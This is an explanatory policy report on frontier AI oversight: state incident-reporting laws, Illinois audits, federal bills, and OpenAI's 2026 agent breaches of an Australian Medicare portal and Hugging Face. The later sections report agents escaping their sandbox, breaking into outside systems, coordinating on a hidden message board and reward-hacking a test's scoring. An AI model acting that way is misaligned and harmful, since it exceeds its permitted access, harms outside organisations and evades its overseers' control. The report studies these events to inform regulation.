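| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Receives reports | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Other schedule for internal-use summaries | Developer chooses | Office must agree |
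| Registration | None | Disclosure statement |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First annual incident report | January 2027 | January 2028 |

New York also defines more carefully when the reporting period starts. Suppose engineers find altered logs on 3 March 2027 that give them good reason to believe a reportable deception has occurred, and they confirm it on 15 March. In New York the report is due on 6 March. In California it is due on 18 March if finding the logs counts as "discovering" the incident, but a developer could argue that discovery means confirmation, which would move the due date to 30 March.

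A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other reported information changes. The required details include nothing about a model's safety, so the filing is closer to business registration than to approval. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the penalty for failing to file at $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing.

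Large developers must also share the office's operating costs, which gives New York a source of money for specialist staff that SB 53 does not provide in California. The office can pass both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. Both states may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's, but only New York requires developers to send it a copy of the federal report. California could therefore receive nothing about an incident that a developer had properly reported to the federal government.

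New York's act has no whistleblower section. Because it copies California's definition of an incident, a breach like the one at Hugging Face might not be reportable there either. But the new office can write regulations, and Wiley notes that these could require additional reports, including more information after an incident. In California, Cal OES can adopt rules only to recognise federal reporting standards, so a broader reporting duty would need an amendment to SB 53.

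## Illinois: annual independent audits and rival designs for outside review

California and New York require large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but neither state requires an outsider to check that they do. Illinois will require an annual independent audit from 2028 under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which shares California's definitions and most of its publication duties. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their procedures work as intended.

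### What the auditor examines

The audit duty applies to large frontier developers, defined by the same compute and revenue thresholds as in California. Each must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Legislators originally planned to start in 2027. They amended the bill to clarify the auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of confidential information, according to a local news report, Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The amendments responded to concerns from several parties, including Anthropic, which would itself be audited.

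The duty to publish and follow a framework begins on the same day as the audit duty, so an auditor who started in January 2028 would have very little conduct to examine. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports could come much later.

The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which covers the framework, the transparency reports on new models, the summaries of risk from internal use and the ban on misleading statements. The duty to report incidents within 72 hours is in section 15, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported incidents to the state on time. The auditor does have to check whether the company follows its own procedure for identifying incidents, because the framework must describe one.

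This gap is odd, because the act requires audits to cover incident reporting when developers follow a federal rule instead of the state's. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois can allow this substitution if the federal rule's requirements, including its audits, are at least substantially equivalent.

In the report, the auditor must say whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material departures and recommend improvements. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior staff to carry out the framework and given them enough authority. The report describes the auditor's methods, the kind of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it.

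### Who chooses the auditor, and who sees the report

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who needs no state licence. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm that has hired such specialists could qualify. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

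The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid notes and copies. The act does not expressly give the auditor a right to interview employees or test a model. If a developer promised in its framework to run a biological weapons test before every release, the auditor could ask for the test records, but it is less clear that the developer would have to let the auditor question the testers or repeat the test.

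Once the auditor delivers the report, the developer has 30 days to make a redacted version public, along with a summary. It sends the same redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General. The developer can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed.

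Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act allows redactions in the version they see too. Another provision exempts "any unredacted version" officials hold from the state's public records law. Legislators therefore seem to have expected officials to have a full report at least sometimes, although the act gives them no clear right to demand one.

### What happens after an adverse finding

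Suppose a developer commits in its framework to run a cyberattack test before each release, and the auditor finds that it skipped the test for one model. The developer receives the auditor's report on 1 June 2028. By 1 July it must publish the summary and the redacted report and send the state its copies.

The act does not require the developer to run the missing test, adopt the auditor's recommendations or withdraw the model. But a developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the act, so the auditor has given the Attorney General evidence for a lawsuit. The penalty can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

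The developer could also remove the promise from its framework. It would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, and the next auditor would judge the company against the weaker version. Audits make broken promises easier to discover, which gives developers another reason to promise little.

### Three questions for an outside reviewer

The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company followed its own framework. A reviewer could also assess whether the framework is adequate or whether the model is safe. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews and from audits of the AI systems.

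In this invented example, a framework calls for stronger safeguards if a model completes at least 50 percent of a set of cyberattack tasks.

| Question | What the reviewer needs | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its framework? | Test records and release decisions | Yes. It ran the test, and the model completed 40 percent |
| Is the framework adequate? | The tasks, the threshold and the reasons for them | No. The tasks are unlike real attacks |
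| Is the model safe? | The model itself, with tools and few safeguards | Doubtful. With better tools it completes 70 percent |

A company can follow an inadequate framework perfectly, or neglect its framework and still release a harmless model. A customer who reads that a developer "passed an independent audit" could easily think the auditor found the model safe, when the auditor found only that the developer followed its own framework.

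A finding that the model is safe may also go out of date as soon as the developer gives the model a new tool, whereas a finding that the company ran its test in March remains true.

An Illinois auditor can examine more than whether a company followed its own framework. The framework must address ten topics, such as risk thresholds and the security of model weights, and the auditor can report that one is missing. The assessment of internal controls may also show that a team is too weak to do its job. But if the company has described its risk threshold and kept to it, the act gives the auditor no basis for finding non-compliance merely because the threshold is too high.

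### How a compliance review is done

A reviewer first has to turn the framework into something that can be checked. Homewood and colleagues say the reviewer can use the text as it stands, break it into specific controls and check each one, or break it into processes and rate how well developed each is. For example, "We secure our model weights" is hard to check as written, but it might be rewritten as the control "no employee can copy the weights without a second person's approval", which the reviewer can compare with access records.

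Homewood and colleagues then sort the evidence into four kinds:

- structural, such as organisation charts and published policies;
- procedural, such as internal reports on how the company carries out a policy;
- operational, such as interviews with staff about what actually happens;
- technical, such as monitoring systems and code.

A reviewer who saw only structural evidence could confirm that a safety team formally existed, but would need operational and technical evidence to find out whether anyone listened to the team.

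Homewood's team suggests a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive version of the review. In the minimal version, a large accounting firm reads structural evidence at irregular intervals, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the comprehensive version, an accounting firm and subject experts see all four kinds of evidence every 12 months. The company publishes a summary and delays certain development or release decisions until it complies in key areas. Illinois matches or exceeds the comprehensive version on timing and publication but, like the minimal version, does not require a company that fails an audit to delay development or release.

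A review takes up a good deal of the company's time. Managers negotiate the terms, employees sit for interviews and lawyers supervise what the reviewer reads. Fees rise with the length of the review, which takes longer if the relevant records are scattered across several teams. Some of the time and expense is the same whatever the scope, so the burden is heaviest for small companies. Illinois avoids part of that problem by requiring audits only of large developers. The paper suggests that a company appoint one person to deal with the reviewer and involve its lawyers early.

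Confidentiality is a harder problem, because a reviewer may learn how the company protects its model weights and where that protection is weak. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later exploited it to access customer data from the bank Capital One. Companies can log every file a reviewer opens, limit each reviewer to part of the material and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Reviewers can also find weaknesses for the company to fix, so review may improve security overall.

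According to the paper, the main expected benefit is better compliance. It cites research that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell auditors about problems they kept from senior management. Employees may also censor themselves in front of an outsider, so interviews alone are weak evidence. The cited research comes from other industries. At least one author worked for METR, which the paper lists among possible reviewers.

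### California's voluntary system

In late summer 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills on outside review. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems.

According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set up a process for selecting and regulating these organisations. The agency will also convene working groups on standards and methods. Each organisation will report annually to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after the state designates it, so the first reports may not arrive until 2029.

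A California State Senate press release from the bill's author describes the system as voluntary. A developer can therefore decline a review, and has good reason to if it expects a bad result. To encourage participation, an early draft would have had courts presume that a developer took reasonable care if its certified model injured someone, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The digest of the enacted version does not include this protection.

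That draft also differed from Illinois's approach by making certification depend on the reviewer's plan for keeping risks acceptable. Under a later draft, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the state would have written minimum standards for compliance with California law and advanced standards reflecting emerging best practice. The final law leaves much of this to the working groups.

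The voluntary system could still gain some legal force through SB 53 if a developer promised in its safety framework to use a designated organisation.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed reviewers

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require two separate reviews. Its July 2026 text includes an annual compliance audit worded much like Illinois's, but with clearer access to staff and systems. The audit would apply to developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Because the revenue threshold is lower than in the state laws, the bill could cover a well-funded start-up that those laws miss.

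Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation would review whether the company's framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The review would cover internal deployment.

The bill defines acceptable as a level of risk that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh. If *B* is the expected benefit, and each possible catastrophe has a probability *p* and a cost *D*, one way to write the test is

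B > the sum of p × D over all the catastrophes.

Suppose a model offers expected benefits of $30 billion and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes the test. If the chance were 4 percent, the expected loss would be $40 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities to within a few percentage points, so the result may depend heavily on the reviewer's assumptions. The test would also allow a very large risk if the expected benefits were larger, even when customers received the benefits and everyone else bore the risk.

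The organisation would report at least every six months, sending its report to the department and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not edit the findings before officials read them. If the developer received the report on 1 March, it would have to tell the organisation by 15 March how it planned to respond. The organisation would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate, and the developer would have to send its own report to the department by 31 March.

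Three further provisions make this a continuing duty. The reviewer must send a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The department can order an extra assessment after an incident or a substantial change to a model. If the reviewer finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model.

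Reviewers would have some reason to be strict, because the department would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out not to keep risk acceptable, unless the organisation had identified the failure and the developer had ignored its advice. But the bill would shield licensed reviewers from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct, so victims could not sue a reviewer that had merely been careless.

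### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. The law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), reports that outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each covered developer and its models. Like the reviewers in the FRONTIER Act, they would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department, but only if the bill lists that risk.

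Commerce could then act only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. Commerce would have to show that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale California calls catastrophic, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage.

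Anthropic has an interest in these limits. In June the Commerce Secretary sent a letter that forced it to switch off two models, on the evidence of what the company called a narrow jailbreak. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have had to persuade a judge that a mass-casualty event or a billion-dollar loss was close. A court hearing would protect developers against arbitrary orders, which also concern the Center for American Progress. But the model would stay available while the judge considered the evidence, unless the judge acted quickly.

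The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which could include the Illinois audit, depending on the final wording. Anthropic would follow one set of rules that it had helped to write instead of several, although national rules would also cover developers in states that have no such law. The draft was at an early stage in November and competes with several other proposals.

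### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on frontier AI. The companies agreed to four layers of control, according to the National Law Review. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator tests both, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the company fixes any problems.

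The accord is voluntary. It sets no standards for the auditor's qualifications, independence or methods, and does not require anyone to publish the results or send them to the government. Signatories suggested that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might penalise a company that publicly promised audits and then failed to carry them out. That would not apply to a new developer that had never made such a promise. Cato also asks who would decide whether a company's controls were "robust", and whether a good audit would protect the company from government action.

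Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a developer. Anthropic committed to admitting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could watch a release decision as the company makes it, whereas an annual auditor has to reconstruct it from records. But an evaluator who spends months among the company's staff may come to depend on their goodwill.

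There is little evidence yet of what either promise has changed. The National Law Review treats as an open question whether the accord's signatories will conduct meaningful audits, and it is unclear whether any embedded evaluator has started work.

### The designs compared

| Design | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Licensing | Access | Publication | Route to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
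| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Developer | Developer; the fee cannot depend on the result | None | Materials reasonably necessary | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Developer sends the redacted report |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (law; reviews voluntary) | Developer, if it wants a review | Presumably the developer | State registry and designation | Presumably what the developer agrees to | Unclear for single reviews | Reviewers report annually to the state |
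| FRONTIER Act adequacy review (bill) | Developer, from licensed bodies | Presumably the developer | Commerce Department | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Reviewer reports directly; 72 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft (private draft bill) | Unclear | Unclear | Registration with Commerce | Unclear | Unclear for reviews | Evaluator warns Commerce within 72 hours of an imminent listed risk |
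| White House accord (voluntary) | Company | Presumably the company | None | Not specified | None required | None |
| Embedded evaluators (pledge) | Unclear | Unclear | None | Presumably continuous, on site | Unclear | Unclear |

How findings reach the regulator may matter most when they are serious. In Illinois, the company can keep the report for 30 days before officials must receive it. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both require the reviewer to contact the government directly in an emergency.

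### The case for flexible private review

Cato argues that flexible review allows a specialised auditor to find flaws in a company's procedures before anyone is harmed. If something goes wrong, the audit would help a court distinguish recklessness from an accident. Cato also argues that letting companies choose an unlicensed auditor avoids the usual problems of government licensing.

The National Law Review also argues that a law specifying technical safeguards could soon be obsolete, while a duty to have effective controls and independent testing may last longer. This approach has precedent, since companies in banking and cloud computing already rely on private reviewers for security.

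Licensing could delay adequacy reviews under the FRONTIER Act, whereas Illinois's audits do not depend on a licensing decision. The reviews would begin a year after the Commerce Department first licensed an organisation with capacity for a client. If the department was slow, or found no applicant independent enough, the largest developers would have no adequacy review in the meantime.

The need for flexibility is a stronger argument against detailed technical rules than against rules on auditor independence. Legislators could let auditors choose their own tests and still prevent companies from choosing the auditor.

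### Auditors chosen and paid by the company

An auditor who depends on a developer for next year's work has a reason to be lenient. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but the developer hires an auditor every year and can replace a strict one with a lenient one. The act does not require the developer to explain why it changed auditors, and does not penalise an auditor for a careless report.

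The auditor's position can be written in much the same way as the company's own choice about reporting. Let *G* be what the auditor gains from a lenient report, mainly by keeping the client. Let *V* be what it would lose if somebody discovered the leniency, and *r* the chance of that. An auditor that cares only about money goes easy when

G > rV.

In a hypothetical case, keeping a client is worth $3 million to an auditor, and being caught treating that client leniently would cost the auditor $40 million in other business. If the chance of being caught is 5 percent, the expected loss is $2 million, so leniency is more profitable. At 10 percent, the expected loss rises to $4 million, and an honest report is the better choice.

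The FRONTIER Act would raise V by putting the auditor's licence at risk, and its extra assessments would raise r. In Illinois, V depends largely on the auditor's reputation and any liability under other laws. Publication raises r a little, but readers of a redacted report would struggle to notice what the auditor had overlooked.

The small market for these audits makes the problem worse. Few companies train models above the threshold and earn enough to qualify, so an auditor that lost one client might have few others. Large accounting firms depend less on any single developer, but they may sell other services to the developers they audit, and the Illinois act does not specify whether such contracts count as a "financial interest".

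Other industries give reasons to take the concern seriously. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors reported factory pollution more truthfully when the factories no longer chose and paid them. In Brazil, the Brumadinho dam collapsed in 2019 after an outside firm had certified its stability. Neither case involved software, and auditors of AI developers may have more to lose from a public failure. But they have the same incentive to please the companies that hire them, and no enacted American law removes it.

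Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the act. Legislators could extend that charge to cover the audits, and the agency could then assign an auditor to each developer and have a second auditor recheck a sample of the first one's work. Auditors could still choose their own methods, but developers could no longer replace them.

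## What regulators learned from OpenAI, and when

After two break-ins in 2026, governments depended on OpenAI for information about agents that the company was still testing. In June an agent got into an Australian government website, and officials found out 84 days later, when OpenAI emailed them. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which announced the attack before OpenAI had worked out its own agents were responsible.

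### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, runs an online portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then got into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

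| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the national cyber security authorities | 89 |
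| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office knows | 93 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 98 |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry | 110 |
| 10 November | The government publishes 18 recommendations from its Rapid Review | 145 |

The tabled documents date the access to the early morning of 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

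The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of some program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. Its review found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. But anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it until Services Australia began repairs in mid-September. OpenAI had known about the flaw for at least 29 days before sending a warning.

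### Detection and disclosure

OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover the access and at least 29 more to report it. A reporting deadline that started when the company learned of the access would have affected only the reporting delay. To discover the access sooner, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents more closely while they worked.

OpenAI found the access while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Australia therefore learned of it partly because of a breach at an unrelated company. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

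OpenAI says the remaining delay occurred because it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that relies largely on the Guardian's reporting, adds that OpenAI now thinks it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". The EU's Code of Practice already lets a company leave facts it doesn't yet know out of its first report.

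The email also went to an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said it attracts hoaxes. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that incident reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's report met none of these requirements, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

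That criticism is a little harsh, because the inbox existed for reports of this kind and OpenAI had offered to brief the agency and supply evidence. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email. But OpenAI had easier ways to reach senior officials. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's Sam Altman about a week before the email, and said Altman had not mentioned the breach.

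On 16 September OpenAI published six reports and a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning model behaviour its developer did not intend. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* notes that the Medicare case did not appear to be among the six reports. OpenAI puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", partly for security reasons. Delaying publication makes sense because details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, but the same risk is a reason to warn the website's owner immediately.

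Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule, OpenAI had little reason to report. Nobody else had noticed the access, so the chance of detection was low. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the decision to disclose such incidents was left entirely to the companies, so OpenAI faced no obvious penalty for staying silent. It reported anyway, perhaps because it cared about its reputation, wanted good relations with the government or thought it was right. The case is some evidence that companies disclose more than the rule predicts. But OpenAI also decided when to report, whom to tell and what to include.

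### Whether existing laws would have required a report

Australia had no incident-reporting rule for frontier developers. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent did not break any current law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

The rules in other jurisdictions would have required an earlier report if they had applied. The dates below assume that OpenAI became aware of the access on 12 August.

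| Rule | Time allowed | First report due | Whether the event would qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days | 17 August | Doubtful, because the model was in internal testing and the breach did not clearly affect the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August | Almost certainly not, because nobody was hurt and the agent is not known to have deceived OpenAI |
| New York's RAISE Act, had it been in force | 72 hours | 15 August | As in California |
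| China's cybersecurity measures, for a developer there | 1 hour for serious incidents | 12 August | Probably not, because the developer's own systems kept working |

The definitions matter more here than the deadlines. Even if California's reporting deadline had been one hour instead of 15 days, OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Medicare breach.

A report to the EU's AI Office or to Cal OES would not by itself have warned Services Australia that its portal had a security flaw. A law could require the developer to notify the affected organisation as well, without waiting for the regulator to do so.

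### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI established on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident. A reporting deadline that ran from when OpenAI became aware of its own role would have started four days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

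OpenAI had earlier warnings. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by 26 May, 46 days before the attack began, the models had used a software flaw to reach the open internet from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. An internal team noticed. Around that time, the agents also started finding login credentials for Hugging Face, though OpenAI believes this was unrelated to the later breach.

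Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that other signs followed, and that OpenAI missed some and failed to act on others. In its own report, OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The May episode was a near miss, since the models had escaped their sandbox but had not yet broken into Hugging Face. It probably fell outside California's definition because it hurt nobody, and the EU Code sets no deadline for reporting near misses. So even if OpenAI's team had told the company's lawyers about it the same day, the lawyers could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report it to any regulator.

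How OpenAI classified the July attack also affected what it found. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that the company first saw the attack mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Engineers can close a hole in the sandbox, but if the cause is how the models pursue hard tasks, the models may have done something similar in other tests, and someone has to go back and check those tests.

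OpenAI investigated, and by 25 September it had notified dozens of organisations. Its models had bypassed access controls, used exposed passwords or keys, and inserted commands into websites. They had also posted messages on outside sites, in some cases using public wiki pages as noticeboards. The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal reported that those affected included the US Commerce and Education departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

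### The reports of 26 August

OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as a technical report and the findings of two non-profit research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI's reports covered the sequence of events, how the agents communicated, which systems they entered and how the company planned to improve its security. The outside researchers focused on the agents' behaviour.

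METR and Redwood found that more than 1,000 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined the attack, according to The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info*. OpenAI's own account also describes the board and how it disappeared and was rebuilt before the attack. The number of agents involved suggests that OpenAI could not attribute the breach to one faulty agent.

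OpenAI discussed the attack in connection with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, for instance by finding the answers online. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test's scoring program worked, rather than in stealing the answers. Moving the answers somewhere safer would stop an agent that wanted to copy them, but an agent trying to understand the scoring program might attack whichever system it thought it could learn more from.

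This was more scrutiny than most incidents receive, and OpenAI published findings that embarrassed it. But the agents ran in OpenAI's tests, so outsiders depend on the company for most of the evidence about what the agents read, wrote and reasoned. Hugging Face has an independent record of what reached its servers. A reviewer could compare that record with OpenAI's evidence and ask OpenAI about any intrusion that appeared only in Hugging Face's logs.

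Some of OpenAI's statements about the two breaches would be hard to check without broad access.

| OpenAI's statement | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|
| The credentials found in May were unrelated to the July attack | Agent records from both months, including runs that OpenAI considers irrelevant |
| An unreleased model did most of the work | Records showing which model ran each agent, and ideally access to the model |
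| Current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach | The original records, the monitoring system and its rate of false alarms |
| The agent in the Medicare portal did not reach patient records | The agent's records and the portal's own server logs |

The statement about monitoring deserves particular caution because OpenAI could assess the system, which examines the models' chain of thought, knowing what had gone wrong. A system that flagged every run would also have caught the attack, so its false alarm rate matters too. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in 100,000, a billion runs would produce 10,000 false alarms, and the security team might not reach the real one in time. An alarm also achieves little if nobody acts on it, and people at OpenAI had already seen the models reach the internet in May.

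Australia is better placed to check the statement about patient records. Services Australia has its own logs, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, has helped with a separate forensic investigation.

Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that OpenAI's report made the case against self-monitoring better than his group could. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because OpenAI's review found breaches that the affected governments had missed, and no outside body could easily have searched billions of runs in its place. But OpenAI started that search only after a victim had gone public.

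### Five weaknesses in developer-supplied data

Regulators can lose information at several points before a report reaches them, and the report itself may be incomplete or impossible to check.

| Weakness | Example from 2026 | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Events the developer does not detect | The Medicare access, for up to 55 days | A duty to monitor agents during tests |
| Events it does not class as reportable | The models' escape to the internet in May | A wider definition that includes near misses |
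| Late reports | At least 29 days between discovery and the email to Services Australia | A short deadline for a partial first report |
| Selective records | OpenAI decides which past runs to search and which cases to notify | A right for the regulator to draw its own samples |
| Reviewers without means of checking | OpenAI's statement about its monitoring system | Access to original records and systems |

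These weaknesses call for different remedies, and a heavier fine for late reports addresses only one of them directly. Let *d* be the share of incidents that a developer detects, *c* the share of those that it classes as reportable, and *t* the share of those that it reports on time. The share of all incidents that reach the regulator on time is then

d × c × t.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer detects 60 percent of incidents, classes half of those as reportable and reports 80 percent of those on time. The regulator would then receive timely reports on 24 percent of incidents. If heavier fines made every report punctual, that figure would rise only to 30 percent. If a wider definition instead raised the share classed as reportable to 90 percent, it would rise to about 43 percent. In both OpenAI cases, the company failed to detect an event or did not treat it as serious enough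 to report before any reporting deadline would have begun.

Records can be selective without anyone being dishonest. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI was reviewing agent tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), so the review does not cover earlier tests. OpenAI notifies an organisation when a model's misaligned behaviour may have bypassed its security, disrupted its service or otherwise harmed its website. This standard is broader than California's, but OpenAI wrote it and applies it. OpenAI also generally withholds the organisations' names, so outsiders cannot easily ask them whether its description was accurate.

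A regulator could rely less on this selection if its own staff read a random sample of test runs. The sample would show roughly how often the developer overlooked ordinary misconduct, but it would probably miss very rare events. If one run in ten million involved a break-in, a sample of 10,000 runs would have about a 0.1 percent chance of including one. The regulator would have to rely on monitoring, victims and whistleblowers to learn of such events. An embedded evaluator might also have heard about the May escape if OpenAI's engineers were free to mention it.

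### Australia's plan of 10 November

Australia's Rapid Review, which several agencies carried out under the Prime Minister's department, recommended considering mandatory reporting, by fixed deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving AI agents. The government accepted all 18 recommendations and said it would legislate duties for frontier AI companies operating in Australia, with a new regulator to enforce them. It plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

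Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to secure their models throughout development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, notify the government of incidents "rapidly", publish safety frameworks and adapt to new standards. None of these duties requires approval before release. Because the security duty covers development, it could apply to a model like the unreleased OpenAI model that got into the Medicare portal.

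The government has not yet defined a frontier AI company, a serious risk or a notifiable incident. It also has not set the reporting period or the level of the penalties. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said the time between someone finding a software flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If he is right, even New York's 72-hour deadline could be too slow to warn the owner of a vulnerable website, although it might suit a fuller report to the regulator.

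The Rapid Review also suggested a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). Such an offence would give companies less reason to avoid looking for incidents. A company could not escape liability by showing that it did not know about the harm, because a court could find that reasonable steps included monitoring.

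But the offence could also discourage reporting if prosecutors could use a company's incident report against it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a report costs a developer $2 million and concealment costs it $3 million on average. If the report also brought a 10 percent chance of a $20 million criminal fine that the developer would otherwise avoid, the average cost of reporting would rise to $4 million and concealment would be cheaper.

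"Limited use protections" could prevent this. The existing protections restrict when the authorities can use certain information that a company has volunteered. The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence recommended in October that the government expand them, and the Rapid Review recommended exploring similar protections for reports of incidents and vulnerabilities. The ministers did not mention limited use protections in their announcement. If reporting became compulsory, the protections would have to cover more than voluntary disclosures. They would also need limits, so that a company could not gain immunity for reckless conduct by reporting it first.

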